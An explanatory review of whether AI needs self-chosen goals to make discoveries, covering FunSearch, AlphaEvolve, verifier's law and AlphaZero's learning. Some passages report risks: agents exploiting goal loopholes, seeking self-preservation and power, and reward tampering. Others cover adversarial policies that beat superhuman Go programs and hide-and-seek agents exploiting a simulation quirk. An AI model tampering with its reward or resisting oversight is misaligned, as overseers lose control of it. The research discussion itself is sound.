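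The counterexample also does not prove the opposite generalisation, that a fixed objective could lead to every discovery. Failed searches are hard to use as evidence against this claim, because somebody can always propose a better objective. Estimating how often fixed objectives work would require counting the failures, which a list of successes leaves out.

### Scientific advances without autonomous agents

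Some safety researchers hope to use AI for scientific progress without building systems that pursue their own goals in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. The agent may exploit a loophole in the goal people gave it, or learn a different goal that happened to fit its training. Bengio and colleagues also argue that almost any goal can give an agent reasons to preserve itself and seek power.

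*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could take the form of many services that each perform tasks, instead of one mind-like agent. Because AI research also consists of tasks, these services can include developing new ones, and together they could eventually reach superintelligent ability across almost all fields. Human goals would guide the work, with help from models that predict what people would approve of. Agents would be one product among others, and progress would not depend on them. The proposal is both a forecast and a recommendation, which Drexler describes as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). He still expects ample risks, including that someone might use the services to build a dangerous agent.

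Bengio and colleagues have proposed a system called Scientist AI, which is so far a research plan. One component would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to estimate how probable an answer is. Developers would fix a training objective that has a single best solution and does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. People could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, so that it is not given an incentive to shape events to match its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to assist scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to help develop more capable AI safely. They argue that its predictions could also guide the design of experiments without a reinforcement learning agent.

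Both proposals depend on the premise that a system can find something experts had missed without choosing its own goals, and a discovery made under a fixed objective supports that premise. FunSearch fits Drexler's picture well, because each of its components has a narrow task and none plans actions in the outside world. But its success does not show that such services could together do all of research, which includes deciding what to work on, or that companies would prefer them to agents.

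The support for Scientist AI is weaker. FunSearch improved a score, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a system that forms theories and estimates how likely they are to be true. AlphaFold comes closer because it answers questions about proteins without acting on anything, but it predicts structures rather than producing theories to explain them.

A system with a fixed objective can still be agentic. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and a system can have that ability while its goal never changes. AlphaZero plans and acts to win, though only in board games. The pebble collector has one unchanging reward, and it might recruit people and build a company to pursue it. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and consumes all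 available resources. Silver and Sutton want agents to act autonomously over long periods and accept that this would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

An agent may even be able to change its fixed objective. FunSearch could not alter its evaluator, but an agent with wider access might take control of the mechanism that issues its reward and give itself the maximum. Bengio and colleagues call this reward tampering, and they cite a theoretical result that, where it is feasible, tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward. Whether an objective stays fixed therefore depends on what the system can access as well as on what people specified.

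## The view that the successes depend on cheap checking

Someone can accept that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made real discoveries under fixed objectives and still doubt that their method would work in most of science. On this view, the successes cluster in games, mathematics and code because computers can score candidates there quickly and reliably, and whether a system chose its own goals matters much less.

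### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei states this view compactly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

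Verifier's law holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions. People must agree on what a good solution is. Checking one solution should take seconds, and it should be possible to check many at once. The score should closely track a solution's real quality, which Wei calls low noise. It should also rank solutions rather than only accept or reject them.

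Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, a task that meets all five conditions. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

The condition about graded scores is less strict for training than for a single search. A developer training a model on many problems can average its passes and failures, so a model that solves 30 of 100 problems ranks above one that solves 20. A search for the answer to one problem has no such average to improve. This may explain why AlphaProof could learn from a proof checker, while the FunSearch researchers excluded theorem proving.

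Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark without easy checking would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The record of discoveries has the same weakness. Novikov and colleagues focused on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because those fields usually allow automatic scoring. Their successes would therefore cluster in those fields even if the method also worked elsewhere.

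The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute. For example, nobody knows whether an eight-dimensional cap set of 513 points exists, so a long failure to find one would be weak evidence against the law.

### Davis on the range of problems

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made a similar point as a criticism eighteen months earlier. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he argued that FunSearch suits only a very limited category of mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had written that FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a graded score and a fixed program in which one part can evolve. Davis suspected that it would not work at all without these.

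He added two conditions. An algorithm of the chosen form must be able to solve the problem at least approximately, which people can seldom know beforehand. There must also be many partly successful solutions between the worst and the best, so that the search can improve gradually. He did not think that meeting all the conditions would guarantee success, and he asked how many other problems the researchers had tried, a number their paper does not report.

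The cap set problem shows how narrow the category can be. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as γⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions, and mathematicians want to find γ. A construction proves a lower bound on γ, and a program can score constructions by size. FunSearch, with help from the researchers, raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Proving an upper bound requires ruling out every larger set, and a partial proof has no obvious score. When Davis wrote, the upper bound had been 2.756 since 2017. The comparison is only suggestive, because upper bounds are also very hard for people to prove.

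Davis went further and saw "essentially zero reason to believe" that FunSearch or any related technique would help with society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges. Later results contradict the engineering half of that forecast. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across Google's data centres, and a way of dividing up calculations that cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 per cent. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called these gains impressive and conceded that the method had worked on many more problems than he had thought reasonable to assume.

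He still saw little reason to expect it to be useful in science outside mathematics. That now looks doubtful too. *How our Gemini-powered coding agent is scaling impact across fields* (Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team, 2026) reports 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. It also reports that a neural network for planning electricity grids now finds workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14. These are the company's own figures, and Google describes the grid work as a demonstration in simulations. The results are also better tools for scientists and engineers, a more modest achievement than a new scientific theory.

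Davis's claim about the kind of problem has held up better. In every one of these projects, a computer could calculate a score. Problems of this kind span far more subjects than he expected in 2024, but AlphaEvolve still requires a score that a computer can calculate.

### The evaluation budget

A short calculation shows why slow checking is such an obstacle. If a search tries N candidates, each evaluation takes time t, and k evaluations can run at once, the total time is

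$$T = \frac{N\,t}{k}$$

FunSearch used about a million samples from its language model. If each had needed a week-long laboratory test, with ten tests running at a time, the search would have taken about 1,900 years. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, but at that rate 5,000 would still take about ten years.

The last improvements would take up most of the 1,900 years. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on a problem related to cap sets. The right-hand column applies the same laboratory conditions, assuming each call produces one program to test.

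| Calls to the language model | Points below the best possible score | Time with week-long tests, ten at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 | none |
| 840 | 468 | 1.6 years |
| 88,548 | 75 | 170 years |
| 1,732,100 | 0 | 3,300 years |

A laboratory could therefore close 60 per cent of the gap in under two years. Slow checking is a much bigger obstacle to reaching a perfect score than to making a useful improvement. A search usually has to get close to the best possible score to beat experts who have worked on a problem for decades.

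The figures also leave out failed runs. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 attempts to construct a cap set directly in eight dimensions, or one in 35, reached 512 points. If each attempt used a million samples, one success would require 35 million evaluations on average, which would take the same laboratory about 67,000 years.

A better generator reduces N. When the FunSearch researchers replaced the language model with hand-written rules for altering programs, the search needed more than a million attempts to come within 800 points of the best possible score, whereas the version with the language model came within 468 points after 840 calls. Davis called AlphaEvolve's further drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected". Stronger language models probably explain some of that drop, since Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model or removed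 information about the problem from the model's instructions.

But the figure of 5,000 understates how much checking AlphaEvolve does, because for many mathematical problems each sample is itself a search program that may run for 1,000 seconds. If checking one construction took a millisecond, a single program could check a million of them. A laboratory with week-long tests could not run this inner search, so the estimate of ten years is probably too optimistic.

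A proxy evaluator reduces t for most candidates. Suppose a simulator takes one minute per candidate, again with ten running at once. It could score a million candidates in 69 days, and the laboratory could then test the best 50 in five weeks, for a total of about 15 weeks. Google found its scheduling rule in a similar way. A simulator scored candidates on past workloads, the researchers tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain.

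How much laboratory work the simulator saves depends on how well it ranks candidates. If it places the best ones outside the top 50, the laboratory will never test them. Random errors also increase the number of measurements needed. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many measurements, so detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

Running more tests at once helps only up to a point, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's improved program for multiplying matrices took 15 successive changes. If each had depended on a week-long test of the one before, even the largest laboratory would have needed at least 15 weeks for the search.

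### Predictions that separate the three views

If easy checking explains the successes, they should depend more on how easily and reliably solutions can be checked than on how hard the problem is. A search should succeed sooner on the easier to check of two problems that experts find equally hard.

People who think self-directed novelty is necessary expect systems to fail even where checking is quick, if the score is deceptive or the solution needs a new concept. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze fits this expectation, since score-driven search nearly always failed there even though a simulator scored each robot quickly. Someone who thinks the successes depend on quick checking can reply that the score, distance from the goal, was a poor measure of progress, so the maze did not meet Wei's condition of low noise. That is reasonable, but it means people may not know whether a score meets the condition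 until a search has failed.

A system that chooses what to explore still has to test what it finds. Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations even on the medium maze. If each evaluation took a week and ten ran at a time, that many would take about 35 years. Where experiments are slow, more freedom over goals would help only if it greatly reduced the number of experiments.

The disagreement with those who think a fixed objective is enough is mainly practical. If the successes depend on easy checking, we should expect agents that learn from real-world measurements, as Silver and Sutton propose, to progress slowly until researchers have a good simulator or a very efficient generator.

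The view also predicts that different search systems should do about equally well with the same evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives this some support, since its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. But it fell short on the other four, and it beat two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems with equal budgets, so the design of the search also matters. In the talk *FunSearch* (2026), Fawzi, one of the system's creators, lists fast evaluation with a graded signal among the features that mattered, along with the difficulty of the search and the use of short programs.

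Easy checking also does not reliably predict which problems within a field will see progress. In its first test, AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 mathematical problems and could score its answers automatically on all of them. It improved on the best known answer in about 20 per cent of cases and matched it in about 75 per cent. Ease of checking does not explain that difference, though many of the matched answers may already have been the best possible.

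A superhuman result reached with few, slow or noisy evaluations would count against the view. Suppose that after only 50 month-long tests, a system found a better material than any expert had. A defender might reply that the system had first trained on thousands of earlier measurements or had used a simulator. That could be a good explanation, but if defenders can look for a hidden source of cheap checking after every such success, no success could count against the view. A fair test would therefore settle in advance which evaluations count, including those used in training. Repeated failures on problems with cheap checking would also count against the view, provided that people knew better solutions existed.

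### How the set of cheaply checked problems can grow

People can make a problem easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei gives the example of software, where reading code for errors is tedious but a thorough set of tests can check any new program quickly. Formal proof languages do something similar for mathematics by letting a computer do the repeated checking instead of an expert. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* holds that a mathematical discovery made by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

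Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that machine checking will spread to all other knowledge work, with language models certifying that a document is accurate, consistent and even original. Such checks would be fast and easy to run in large numbers, but much less reliable than a proof checker, and a long enough search against them would tend to find their mistakes.

Simulators shorten each evaluation, while automated laboratories mainly let more evaluations run at once. A laboratory that could run 10,000 week-long tests at a time would finish a million in 100 weeks. But it could not speed up a process that takes several years, such as the effect of a diet on health.

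An evaluator that is easy to run can take experts months to build, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* shows. If people can keep building evaluators, the need for easy checking limits how quickly AI-driven discovery reaches new fields, but does not permanently confine it to mathematics and code. That helps the case for fixed objectives, because each new evaluator gives people another objective to set. Building more evaluators does not answer Cao and Yang's concern about concepts whose value nobody yet knows how to measure, since an evaluator's designers have to know what it should reward.

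## What self-play discovered in Go and chess

AlphaZero had nearly ideal conditions for checking results easily, because the rules of a game determine every result instantly and correctly. But its objective was narrow, because only a win, a draw or a loss counted. Such an objective might produce only a player that calculates further ahead than people can, or it might also lead to knowledge of the game that experts lacked and could learn. Go and chess are good games for investigating which happened, because people have studied both for centuries and recorded what they found.

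### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy output **p** gives a probability for each move. The value output v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

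The search uses both outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations and records, for each move a in each position s, how often it has tried the move, N(s, a), and the average value of the positions that followed, Q(s, a). Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

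P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives this formula for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

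For example, let c be 1, and suppose the search has run 10,000 simulations from a position. If the network gives a natural move a probability of 30 per cent and the search has tried it 3,000 times, the move gets a bonus of about 0.01. A bizarre move gets the same bonus if the network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the search has never tried it. A long enough search will therefore examine even moves that the network almost rules out.

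When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. It then turns the visit counts into probabilities π and draws its move from them:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

At the end of the game, the rules give the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

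$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises the policy for differing from the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 5 per cent, but 40 per cent of the search's visits went to it. Training raises the network's probability for that move, so the next search in a similar position starts from a better guess. The method works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone.

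AlphaZero explores by rules that its engineers wrote and that it cannot change. The engineers gave its search a bonus for neglected moves. During training, they also added random noise to the network's move probabilities so that any move might be tried.

### From human games to self-play alone

The name AlphaGo covers several programs that learned in different ways. In the early versions, one network first learned to predict expert players' moves from human games and then improved through self-play, while a second learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. The table gives their main results in Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

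| Program | What it learned from | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | Fan Hui, European champion, 2015 | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 2016 | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Leading professionals, online, 2017 | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | Self-play only | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
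| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | Self-play only | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play only | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60–40 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play only | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

AlphaGo Master used hand-designed features as well as human games, so its match against AlphaGo Zero doesn't cleanly test whether human games hold a program back. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves, which gives a better comparison. This network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the human one.

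They also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without its search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144 with search. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, and search added more than 2,000 points. Silver and colleagues report that in chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so raw speed doesn't explain its success.

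What AlphaZero learned in one game did not carry over to the others. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but researchers trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its best-known move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. It placed a stone on the fifth row near the edge of the board. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, Go tradition strongly disfavoured such a placement at that stage, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake.

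*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. The estimate measures only how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo could make it because it had trained on human games, but it chose the move because its search, drawing on what it had learned from self-play, rated the move above the ones a professional would have considered.

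Fan Hui, who had joined the AlphaGo team as an adviser after losing to the program, was also puzzled at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He later wrote in a Google Arts & Culture exhibition that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". Lee called it "creative and beautiful", according to Gigaom's *AI Minute*, which also claims that the move lost Lee the game. His loss alone doesn't establish that, since AlphaGo won three other games of the match without the move. But Fan Hui's quick understanding of the move suggests that experts could grasp the idea behind it, and that they had missed it because their training steered them away from it.

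Move 37 is weaker evidence about self-play because the program that played it learned first from human games. The move therefore does not show what a system can find from the rules alone.

### Old openings and new ones

AlphaGo Zero provides that evidence. Go players have worked out standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki, and professionals learn many of them. Silver and colleagues searched AlphaGo Zero's training games for these sequences and recorded when each first appeared. The program found five common ones by itself. At 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 47 hours, it most often played a corner invasion that is also common among professionals. It later switched to a previously unknown variation.

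The departures from human sequences are more convincing because the program rediscovered those sequences before it came to play others more often. A program that had never played the human sequences might simply have missed them. AlphaGo Zero's wins with the new variations are good evidence that they are sound, but do not prove the old ones wrong, because both sides in these games were the same program and a sequence can suit one style of play better than another.

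AlphaGo Zero also learned some parts of Go in a different order than people do. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner would. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later, although they are among the first things people learn.

Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". That judgment seems too harsh, given how much human knowledge AlphaGo Zero rediscovered from scratch. In chess, AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings and played each often during training.

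### Human concepts inside the network

A program can play a known opening without understanding why it is good. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network represented concepts that chess players use, such as king safety. They gave it positions from human games, recorded the numbers computed at each layer, and tried to predict each concept from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the prediction is accurate on new positions, the network holds the relevant information in an accessible form. For comparison, they ran the same test on the raw board description and on a network with random weights.

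They tested well over 100 concepts. Many were hard to predict until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, then quickly became predictable. In a separate test, they related AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning to the number of pieces on each side. The implied value of each piece settled close to the conventional value that beginners learn. AlphaZero was not given these values, and its reward included no points for capturing pieces.

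Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought AlphaZero learned to value pieces well between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and after that improved mainly in judging attacks on the king. His account agrees with the measurements, in which AlphaZero also learned the value of pieces first.

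A correlation of this kind can't prove that the network uses a concept when it chooses a move. The method also finds only concepts that researchers already know to look for, and it left the later layers largely unexplained. As AlphaZero improved, its internal activity at first matched Stockfish's formula for threats more and more closely, then less closely. The strongest version may have developed a different, and possibly better, notion of a threat that the method missed.

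AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed in the opposite direction from that of human players. Recorded games from before 1800 nearly always begin with the same pawn move, and players widened their choices over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by trying all 20 legal first moves about equally and then narrowed them down. At the end of training, its preferences were still about as varied as an even choice among seven moves, compared with fewer than four in top human play at the end of the twentieth century.

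The system did not always reach the same conclusions. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at a position in the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening in which experts consider two replies equally good. In two of the runs, the system assigned about 90 per cent probability to one reply, and in the other two it assigned nearly as much to the other. When several strategies win equally often, the objective does not favour any of them, so chance in the early games can determine which one the system adopts.

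### Teaching grandmasters

Players had already learned some things from studying AlphaZero's games, such as its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who study games this way tend to see what their own concepts prepare them to see. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts without naming them in advance.

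They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares the line of play it chooses with others it rejects. If z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line, a concept is a list of numbers w that solves

$$\min \lVert w \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad w^{\top} z^{+}_t \ge w^{\top} z^{-}_t \ \text{ for all } t$$

The vector w must score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, and the minimisation keeps most of w's entries at or near zero. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

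This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To select the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This selection removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. This measure of novelty is indirect, because a concept can be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones even if some player has already had the idea.

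Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
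| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

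Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and so is sacrificing a queen. The combination seemed new, as did the kind of position in which it worked. The players described some of the ideas as "something new" or "not natural". This knowledge is fairly modest, closer to learning when familiar principles fail than to learning a new principle. Cao and Yang would probably not accept it as a new concept, since they require one to make previously unsolvable problems solvable.

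The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and accept that the grandmasters may have improved partly because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for stranger moves in general.

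### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Much more data is available for Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in total. It graded every move using KataGo, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. If KataGo's preferred move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scored 97 out of 100.

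Scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from the sequences of moves in previous games. The researchers defined a game's novel move as the first move that departed from all earlier games, and compared the quality of novel moves with the rest. After 2016–2017, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on average and novel moves by 1.11.

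The figures support a more limited conclusion than the paper's title, which credits novelty with the improvement. Before AlphaGo, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards it was still 0.09 points worse. Professionals could now try new moves with almost no loss in quality, which may mean that they had better ways of telling good new moves from bad ones.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the computer's moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still improved. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between computers to the historical record, so that copied moves would no longer count as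 novel, but this hardly changed the rise in novelty. Memorisation probably explains some of the improvement, but not all of it.

Comparing play before and after 2016 cannot by itself show what caused the change. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment from another study, in which Korean players serving in the army without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The review also reports that the quality of play began to rise only after a free program became available in early 2017, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players seem to have gained less from watching AlphaGo win than from analyzing their own games with a similar program.

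Using KataGo as the judge is somewhat circular, because players who train with such a program will come to agree with it whether or not it is right. KataGo is so much stronger than professionals in ordinary games that its grades are probably sound for most positions, but researchers have found positions where its evaluations are badly wrong.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it consistently without a computer's help.

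Elo ratings did not reveal this weakness. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900 and concludes that people will lose every match against programs like AlphaGo Zero. At 5,185, AlphaGo Zero should lose to a player rated 3,900 about once in 1,600 games. KataGo is a different program, but the calculation would fail for any program with such a weakness. An Elo rating reduces strength to one number, so it cannot represent a player that beats every strong opponent but loses to a particular weak one.

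The gap follows from what self-play optimises. Let w(A, B) be the average result of program A against opponent B. Self-play improves w(A, A′), where A′ is A itself or a recent version of it. A program that nobody could exploit would need a good result against its most awkward opponent, which is

$$\min_{B}\ w(A,B)$$

Perfect play would achieve both, but a program can become very strong against itself while remaining far from perfect. Two copies of the same network share habits and misjudgements. If neither steers the game towards a certain kind of position, such positions will be rare in the training games, and the network will have little chance to correct how it evaluates them.

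*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) argues that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to repair such a weakness. The programs are far stronger than people in normal play, and in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, guarding against attacks need not make a player worse. The paper tests three defences, one of which uses a different type of neural network from KataGo's. One defended program resisted the original attack, but the attacker won again with a slight variation on its old strategy after further training that used only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had required. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack.

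The rules scored every training game correctly, so scoring errors caused none of this. Wei's conditions for easy verification concern how well an evaluator grades the candidates it receives, and self-play met them almost perfectly. Self-play still left a large weakness because the evaluator could only grade the games that the program played, and accurate grading does not guarantee that a search will cover the right games.

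The attacking program did not choose its own goal. It was given the objective of beating KataGo, and it discovered a strategy that worked against several of the strongest Go programs in the world. Changing the opponent was enough to expose a weakness that self-play had missed, even though the rules for winning stayed the same. People who favour self-directed novelty could still take this as support, since a system that sought out unfamiliar positions might have found the weakness itself.

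## Whether self-play sets its own goals

A program that learns by self-play faces a stronger opponent every time it improves, although the rules for winning never change. Someone who thinks superhuman discovery requires self-direction could argue that such a program sets its own goals, because its progress determines what it has to learn next.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a formula that helps to settle this. They write φ(v, w) for the result when program v plays program w, with a positive number if v tends to win. People fix φ when they choose the game. In self-play, the current version v_t trains against itself, so training looks for a new version that satisfies

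$$\phi(v_{t+1}, v_t) > 0$$

Each new version then becomes the opponent to beat, so the immediate objective keeps changing while φ stays the same. Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play open-ended for this reason. But the program never chooses its objectives. Its engineers wrote the rule that it must play its latest version, and that rule and φ determine every objective.

### How an opponent creates a curriculum

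*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of an opponent with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on the usual board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

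Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. It could remove what they call the "problem problem", the need for researchers to keep designing environments for programs to learn in. It could also help with deceptive objectives. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, the walls never moved, so a score-driven search could stay in a dead end indefinitely. In a game, an opponent can learn to beat a strategy that used to work, so the program has to try something else even if it only ever does what seems best at the time. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", and it requires neither a new goal nor a reward for novelty.

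They present this as a hypothesis about what sometimes happens, and say that nothing guarantees a continuing supply of new challenges.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects or lock them in place. The hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The only other reward was −10 for straying too far from the play area.

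This scheme gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The table shows the strategies that appeared and roughly how many games of training came before each.

| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Seekers push ramps against the shelters and jump in | 100 million |
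| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | No figure given |

The counts are approximate, and the paper elsewhere gives 132 million games for the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues had expected that defence to be the last stage. The seekers got past it by exploiting a quirk of the simulation that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

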